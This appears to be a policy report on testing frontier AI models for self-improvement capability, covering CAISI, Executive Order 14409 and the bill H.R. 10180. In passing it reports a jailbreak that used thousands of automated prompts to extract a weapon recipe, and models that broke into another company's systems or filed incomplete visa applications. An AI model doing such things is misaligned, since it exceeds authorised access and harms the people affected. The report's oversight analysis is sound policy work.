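# Testing frontier AI models for self-improvement capability: what the US government could require

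## What self-improvement capability is and why governments want to test for it

Companies that build advanced AI systems use those systems to help build the next ones. A model can write the code for an experiment, monitor a training run for problems and sort through the results, nearly all of which people did until recently. Self-improvement capability is how well a model can do this kind of AI research with little or no human help. The US government already tests some of the most advanced models before release, mainly to see how much they could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress, policy researchers and AI company employees pressed the government to track self-improvement too.

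### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026. Legal definitions must be more precise, and they differ from law to law. Each is based on computing power, the developer's revenue or official designation, so one law can cover a model that another does not.

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding, running and interpreting the experiments that produce better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of these stages are more automated than others, with coding furthest along. Models can also help to monitor large training runs, though there is little data on how well they do it. In one early experiment, models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human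 experts. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the model's own training run, according to the announcement reproduced in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. OpenAI's staff, for example, worked with early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex before any customer could. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing a model before its public release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. It gave Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, according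 to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times reporter's article in The Indian Express.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Some companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others count only a process that runs without people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses the strict definition, full automation. By the loose definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Nobody has shown it in the strict sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper by Sarma, Steratore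 and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A small-scale example between the two definitions is A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent four rounds trying out training techniques on a mid-sized language model, used each round's results to guide the next, and modestly improved the model's scores.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes two ways such a loop could feed itself once AI does all the research. An improvement may let a model of the same ability run on less computing power, so the company can run more copies of its automated researcher on the chips it already has. Or the improvement may make training more efficient, so the company can train a more capable researcher on the same chips. In both cases, the next round of research has more or better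 labour.

### Capability, use and speed-up

Arguments about self-improvement often conflate three quantities that can change independently. Capability is what a model can do when given an AI research task. Use is how much of its research a company actually delegates to models. Research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with AI systems than without them. A government that fears runaway progress cares most about speed-up, but testers can measure capability most directly.

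In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude rewrites AI training code to make it run faster. Claude's best results rose from a threefold speed-up in mid-2025 to a 52-fold speed-up, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself*. That is a very high capability score. But in a hypothetical, ordinary ten-week research project, staff spend two weeks writing and tuning code and eight weeks deciding what to try, waiting for training runs to finish and working out whether the result is real. If the model did the coding instantly, the project would still take eight weeks, making it 1.25 times as fast (10 divided by 8).

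The general rule, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is that if AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at one fifth, no value of *s* gets the total above 1.25. To double the pace of research, AI has to speed up work that fills more than half the time. (Faster training code would shorten the waiting as well, if the gain carried over. It probably would not carry over in full, because a company's engineers have already squeezed their real training code much harder than anyone squeezes a test program.)

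The bottlenecks in that example are real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI agents have beaten humans on part of a research engineering benchmark, but that the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous goals researchers have to manage and the long time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

Heavy use of AI doesn't show how much it speeds up research either. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the typical employee in an internal survey put the gain in output at about four times, and the company thought both figures were probably too high. Nobody can measure the speed-up from a chart of AI progress, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that companies need more and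 more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. In that case, research would be moving faster than it would without AI, but the chart would show nothing unusual.

### How it differs from cyber and biological capability

Testers checking a model for biological misuse have a fairly clear idea of what a bad answer looks like. In the session that the New York Times reporter watched in London, four of the British institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute passes findings like this to the developer, which tries to strengthen the safeguards. The developer can make the model refuse more reliably or let fewer people use it.

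A model that tunes training code well has done a useful job for someone entitled to ask, so a test of AI research has no harmful answer to look for. Any harm would come later, through other capabilities. According to the AI Security Institute, faster research could bring forward models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before people can measure the danger and prepare for it. Faster research would also bring forward the benefits of AI, and perhaps better defences. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the balance would be good or bad, but they see a reason to worry because safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to automate.

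Some of the risks arise in the research itself. The British institute described one in a letter to the prime minister that it published on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, if models produce more code and experiments than staff can check, companies will have to use other models to do the checking, and errors those models miss can carry over into the next generation. Sarma and colleagues describe a security risk. An AI agent that does research inside a company has an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of the agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

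The main user is also different. Safeguards on a public chatbot keep strangers from getting dangerous help, but here the developer wants the capability, trains for it, and uses it internally, so filtering customers' requests does very little. The date of public release matters less for the same reason. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and the institute's letter warns that some of those models may never be released. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A government that tested only models about to be released would not have tested it.

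### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The idea of the loop dates back to at least 1966, when a computing pioneer predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). In its first safety framework, in 2023, OpenAI warned that a self-improving model could bring a burst of progress too fast for anyone to react to. A US national security memorandum and the EU's AI Act also address this concern, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (September 2025).

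An open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", moved the issue up the agenda in Washington. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people signed it on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models. A week later it had more than 1,300 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported for Fortune that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

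The letter says that the effect of automated research is hard to predict and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It also says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Its one request, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Its request does not mention testing models for self-improvement capability, though pacing automated research would seem to require some way of measuring it.

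### Arguments for and against government testing

The simplest argument for a government role is that outsiders cannot see how much AI companies use AI to improve their models. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the companies on how much research they have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas have contributed to better models. The congressman behind the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill of August 2026, says Washington is "flying blind".

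Automated research could also speed up AI progress with little warning and catch the government unprepared, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026). No one knows how large the speedup would be. Even in the cautious scenario in Hyperdimensional's essay, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the boldest, something like superintelligence arrives within a couple of years at most. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two within the next few years, assuming that AI systems come to outdo human researchers on month-long projects. That makes it unlikely even on a generous assumption, but a government that waited to be sure of it would have very little time left to act.

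Most of the public figures on what AI contributes come from company researchers, who have reasons to play it up. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, has said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute told the prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain". Much of the data behind that view also came from developers' internal estimates.

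Sceptics doubt that there is much of a self-improvement loop to test for. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea of AIs producing ever better AIs by themselves "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He argued that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates how much extra research effort a company effectively gains when its models get more capable, and how large that gain must be for progress to keep accelerating on its own. With algorithms improving threefold a year, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark scores, must be worth more than about 15% extra research effort, which compounds to a fourfold gain over ten points. A rough calculation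 from the last two years of progress puts the actual value below that threshold. But the paper also reports almost no evidence on this value, because studies of how AI helps people at work do not measure anything that can be converted into it. The estimate is therefore a weak reason to stop testing. If the feedback loop is weak today but could strengthen as models improve, continued measurement is needed to detect the change.

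The objection that officials would measure badly is harder to answer. Hyperdimensional's essay, written five months before the letter, expresses doubt that policymakers could design good standards for automated research, and says that trying would more likely than not make safety worse. Researchers who favour more measurement share some of the worry. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and barely test the ability to choose research ideas, and that nobody knows how well the scores predict productivity inside a company. A government could therefore run such tests competently and still misjudge the pace of research.

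The essay still proposes a check on companies, with private auditors under public oversight, as in corporate accounting, verifying that developers follow the safety plans they publish. The essay's objection is to officials writing the standards, which could be compatible with an independent test of a model's capability. Such a test would not measure use or speed-up, because the evidence for both is in company records, so Chan and colleagues also want governments to build systems for confidential reporting.

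## How the federal government tests frontier models today

The federal government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies take part voluntarily. In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Trump's 29 September order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The older name is still widely used.

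### How a test works

A test starts with a memorandum of understanding, a voluntary agreement in which a developer gives CAISI access to its models. Five developers have announced agreements: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which also builds frontier models, has not announced one.

The developer then supplies a model, often before its release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. A public chatbot, for example, will usually refuse to plan an attack on a power company's network, whether or not it could plan one.

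CAISI's staff run the tests, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who give regular feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and further assessment after a model's release.

The findings go to the developer, which can use them to fix problems, and to officials, who learn what American models can do and how they compare with foreign ones. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

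The public learns very little about the results of federal testing. CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, such as its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That account relies on unnamed sources, but in November the Associated Press also found, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the reports had stopped and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

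The public can still see some of the office's methods, but not what it finds when it tests a new model. NIST has announced a CAISSI guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the office. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, and the best got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use.

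There is a reasonable case for keeping the results of hacking tests secret, because a detailed account of what a new model can break into would help attackers as well as defenders. The case is weaker for tests of AI research, because a score for how well a model tunes training code might interest a rival company but would be of little use to a criminal.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

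The programme began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order on AI established the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

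Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government (NIST, 2025). FedScoop observed that the new name dropped the word "safety" but that the main job looked much the same. SSTI reported that CAISI's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying "And we're not going to regulate it" after he suggested that companies wanted a place to find out whether a model was safe.

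In May 2026 CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in the programme under updated memoranda, and called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

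### The June executive order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second kind of testing under the security agencies (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order requires a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

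Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. Earlier drafts set the access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

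The 30 days come before a model goes to outside partners, which may be well before its public release. But they do not come before internal deployment, when any self-improvement would happen.

The administration says it keeps this testing voluntary because America leads in AI partly by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents it alongside Trump's removal of Biden's AI policies. But the order also states that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, which agencies must address together. Its section on testing expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

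The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. A White House official said in early August that they had finished on time and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Before a model is released, the tests measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

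For testing self-improvement, the narrow criteria are the biggest of these problems. A model could be excellent at AI research and never qualify, because the threshold depends only on hacking. The two abilities probably rise together to some extent, since both draw on coding skill, but officials would still be guessing at a model's research ability from a test of its hacking.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

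The same month, Commerce Department export controls forced two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the shutdown to the government rather than to any technical or business problem. The controls did not contradict the executive order, at least on paper, because the order's statement about licensing covers only its own section on testing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

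CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the outcome. It attributed the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI czar David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

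These cases give developers reason to doubt that what the order calls "voluntary" is entirely so. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The published rules contain no such requirement, but a company that had watched both cases might well wait for informal approval from Washington before a launch.

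They are also a poor precedent for a new test. CAISI did technical work on a model that the government thought dangerous enough to block, but that work seems to have had little influence. A good test of self-improvement capability could have just as little influence unless officials had some duty to consider the result.

### CAISI's money, staff and standing

CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. The Associated Press puts CAISI's regular budget at about one-eighth of the British AI Security Institute's. Transformer, which counts the loan, says the British institute has almost six times as much funding as CAISI. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

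CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer vulnerabilities, but the companies may have left out findings that were classified or that CAISI gave them privately.

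Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so greater legal power does not explain the difference. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the country's cyber defence agency. Pending American bills would raise CAISI's budget and write its role into law.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall, who replaced him, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In November NIST's director was still filling in as CAISI's director.

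In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Defenders think the office might gain prominence and perhaps funding.

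The June episode supports arguments both for and against moving CAISI closer to the decision-makers. CAISI's testing mattered little when its staff were far from the decision, so moving them closer could help. But the same decision-makers showed little regard for the tests, and without published reports, nobody outside could tell whether a finding had changed before it reached senior officials.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

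On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promise to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

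Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also makes CAISI's job less clear. In the Associated Press article, Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the administration encourages the largest companies to set up or hire their own evaluators.

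Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy and report to him and Wiles. His post, reproduced in AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and three other officials as its leaders. The group has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities and make recommendations, which are due in February 2027. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

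Clayton opposes a pause, arguing that other countries would keep developing the technology while the United States backed away. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he also thinks consumer-protection and product-liability law can already deal with many harms, and he compares his approach to early aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. Scott Kupor, the group's vice chair, has said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to check compliance and pursue enforcement.

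The Force may recommend compulsory measures. Clayton explained why the group was considering mandatory incident reports by citing a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, so automated research that is going well would not produce one.

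The Force's best-known deadline, 31 December 2026, comes from a White House statement about a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the White House posted the statement on X. The companies agreed to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor by that date, according to the passages quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is milder than the account by Hashim and colleagues, who describe the Force as setting a deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors. By the same date, the companies are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The published passages mention no penalty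 for missing a date.

### Whether the official documents cover AI research

None of the main federal documents and statements of 2026 lists AI research ability among the things to test.

| Document or statement | Capabilities or risks covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, announced in May | "National security-related capabilities and risks", with no list | CAISI and other agencies |
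| Executive Order 14409, June | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Security agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify |
| White House accord, September | Systems working as their designers intended; unintended hacking | The companies and independent auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force's request for a study, October | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; model control and accountability | The president's science and technology council |
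| White House statement, December | Alignment in critical areas, including cyber and biological security; unexpected access to systems | Company teams and external auditors |

RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force asked the science council to examine three areas at its first meeting. The closest to self-improvement is "model control and accountability". A study of whether people can keep control of their models could reasonably cover how much of the next model's development those models are doing, but the reported request doesn't require it.

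CAISI could probably test a model's ability to speed up AI research under its present agreements, without waiting for the council, if the developer agreed. The May announcement describes the agreements as flexible enough to respond to new advances in AI, and "national security-related capabilities" is broad enough to include this ability. CAISI may already have run such tests without publishing the results. But it could not require a developer to agree to testing or to hand over internal records.

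## Proposals to measure self-improvement without power to block a model

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180), a short House bill, would add tests of AI research ability to the government's agreements with developers and let officials ask for internal records. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in late August 2026. Neither the bill nor the plans that OpenAI and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published that summer would give anyone the power to stop a model's release.

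### The text of H.R. 10180

The 20 August version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) amends the law that governs NIST's work on AI. It allows NIST's director to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research and development. The director would draw on developers' disclosures and other information.

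The bill also restricts the memoranda of understanding under which NIST tests frontier models before deployment. The director could sign one only if it required the developer to disclose, on request, how much AI systems had helped build the model being tested. The evaluation would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously. The director would decide which models count as frontier models.

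The disclosure would measure use, and the evaluation would measure capability. The bill does not require a measure of the research speed-up, although the trend assessment could include one.

The text gives three examples of what the director might request: a metric that the developer already keeps "in the ordinary course of business", an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and a description of the method behind that estimate.

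### What a developer would hand over

Suppose a company called Northfield has built a new model with a lot of help from its previous one, and has signed a memorandum on the bill's terms. During the project, it merged 10,000 code changes, 8,000 of them written by AI. Northfield's engineers approved 6,000 of the AI-written changes, and the other 2,000 went in after automated checks alone. The director asks for all three items.

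| Item in the bill | What Northfield hands over |
|---|---|
| Existing metric | AI wrote 80% of merged code changes |
| Estimate of work done without human review | 20% of changes (2,000 of 10,000) |
| Method behind the estimate | A change counts as reviewed if an engineer clicked "approve" |

The method is the most useful of the three. Officials ask Northfield to look at a sample of 200 AI-written changes that engineers approved. In 60 of them, the engineer clicked "approve" within ten seconds of opening the change, too fast to have read it. If the same 30% holds for all 6,000, another 1,800 changes had no real review, and the estimate rises from 20% to 38%. Northfield reached the lower figure without lying, by using a generous definition of "human review", a term the bill does not define.

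Counting code changes also misses other kinds of work. Northfield's AI might have chosen and run a third of the experiments with nobody checking, and the figure would still be 20%. If a rival counted experiments or computing time instead, NIST could not compare the two companies. If Northfield changed its method from one model to the next, NIST could mistake the resulting difference for a trend.

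The director could avoid much of this by asking every company for the same counts, since the items in the bill are only examples. But it is unclear whether a developer would have to produce a number it doesn't already have, such as an estimate of its unreviewed work. The item on metrics covers only existing ones. Even if Northfield answered everything in full, officials would not know whether its research had gone any faster.

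### Weak points in the drafting

The bill's conditions bind NIST, so a developer could decline to sign a memorandum. NIST could no longer sign one limited to cyber and biological tests, so if a company objected only to opening its research records, the government might lose those tests too. Five developers have already agreed to testing, and after the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, few would want a dispute with the Commerce Department. But figures on how a company does its research are much more sensitive than access to a finished model.

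The bill is also unclear about existing agreements. The director "may not enter into" a memorandum without the new terms, which suggests that the five existing ones could continue unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic have updated theirs before, and the bill does not specify whether another update would count as entering into a new one. Meta has not announced an agreement, but the conditions would clearly apply if it signed one.

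H.R. 10180 has another gap because it restricts only memoranda of understanding. The law it amends, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, separately lets NIST's director make contracts, including cooperative research and development arrangements. NIST could arguably avoid the bill's conditions by testing a model under a cooperative research agreement, though a lawyer might reply that an agreement's substance matters more than its title. Congress could close this gap by covering any agreement to evaluate a frontier model, and could also set a date by which existing agreements must comply.

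The bill adds the trend assessment to a list of things that the director "may" do, so a director with no interest in the subject could leave it undone. Its supporters make it sound like a requirement. PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, describes it as a new duty for the director. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the lead sponsor's press release, describes the bill as "directing" CAISI to monitor trends.

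The bill does not mention CAISI either. It gives the powers to NIST's director, partly because CAISI has no statute of its own. A Senate bill from February 2026 would give CAISI one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Because the powers go to the director, the provision would survive if CAISI were renamed or closed. But it would not bind the security agencies that test models under the June executive order, or cover any testing that moved to the White House.

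The timing of disclosure also limits the bill. A developer would have to disclose its records only during a pre-deployment evaluation, so it would disclose nothing about a model that never goes to NIST. The bill does not define "deployment". If it means public release, as it usually does in CAISI's work, a company could use a model internally for months before anyone asked about it. Whitesides' office cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as something no federal agency could anticipate. The bill probably would not have helped, because the break-in happened during an internal evaluation.

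The word "autonomously" would leave it unclear what the tests should measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, which would include a tool that completes lines of code. A strict reading would require a model to carry a whole project from idea to result without help. The phrase "autonomously facilitate" is even less clear, because facilitating research normally means helping someone else do it. NIST could satisfy the clause with an afternoon of coding problems or a month-long research project, which would give Congress very different information.

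The bill doesn't define a worrying score or set a minimum amount of time or computing power for a test. It also provides no money. Existing law authorised funds for NIST's AI work only up to fiscal year 2025, and H.R. 10180 renumbers that provision without extending it. Congress can still fund the work, as it does now, but CAISI would have to run a harder test on the same small budget.

No one would have to publish the results, either. Congress would have some claim to them, because Title 15 of the U.S. Code already requires NIST's director to keep the Senate commerce and House science committees "fully and currently informed" about the institute's activities. That duty has had little effect lately, given how long members of Congress have been asking why CAISI's public reports stopped.

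The sponsors would reply that the bill is meant to place few demands on companies. The Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) promises no new regulatory mandates and says that working with NIST would stay voluntary. Harrigan wants to track the technology without "getting in the way of innovation". There is a decent case for this approach, since the bill would cost companies little, members of both parties can support it, and even rough figures like Northfield's would give officials more information than they have today. But Congress could make the programme's terms clear, by defining "autonomously" and settling what happens to existing agreements, without forcing any company to sign.

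Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June 2026. It would have the Commerce Department designate models that cross certain capability thresholds. Developers of those models would have seven days to report dangerous incidents, including evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

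A company could not avoid this by refusing to sign an agreement. But the clause on internal models, which the Institute for Progress quotes in its August report, covers a model that has shown this ability "when unprompted". Developers prompt their models to do AI research every day, so the clause, read literally, could miss the ordinary case of a model that speeds up research because someone asked it to.

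### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require developers of the most capable models to put them through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. It asks Congress to start by giving CAISI permanent legal status, more money and access to classified computing. CAISI could recommend fixes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

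OpenAI describes recursive self-improvement as potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and wants CAISI to treat measuring it as "an urgent priority". It also accepts that tests tied to release would miss a lot, so the blueprint adds periodic assessments by CAISI-certified private assessors, who would examine progress towards self-improvement and powerful models in internal use. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and the assessors would check them using methods CAISI had developed. H.R. 10180 has no comparable system. It would let officials ask for Northfield's 20% figure, but it doesn't assign anyone to verify it.

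In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. She found that the "mandatory" evaluation was close to advisory because CAISI could not withhold permission. She was more concerned that permission would be automatic if CAISI missed its deadline. An overloaded CAISI would miss more deadlines, so the requirement would weaken as its workload grew. She suggested replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

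The deadline matters less for self-improvement than for cyberattacks, because a company can keep using the model internally while the public release waits. Only the blueprint's periodic assessments could catch self-improvement. Khan's more important criticism here is that the companies under assessment would have a large say in what counts as dangerous. There is no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop one with the developers and rely on figures that they supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

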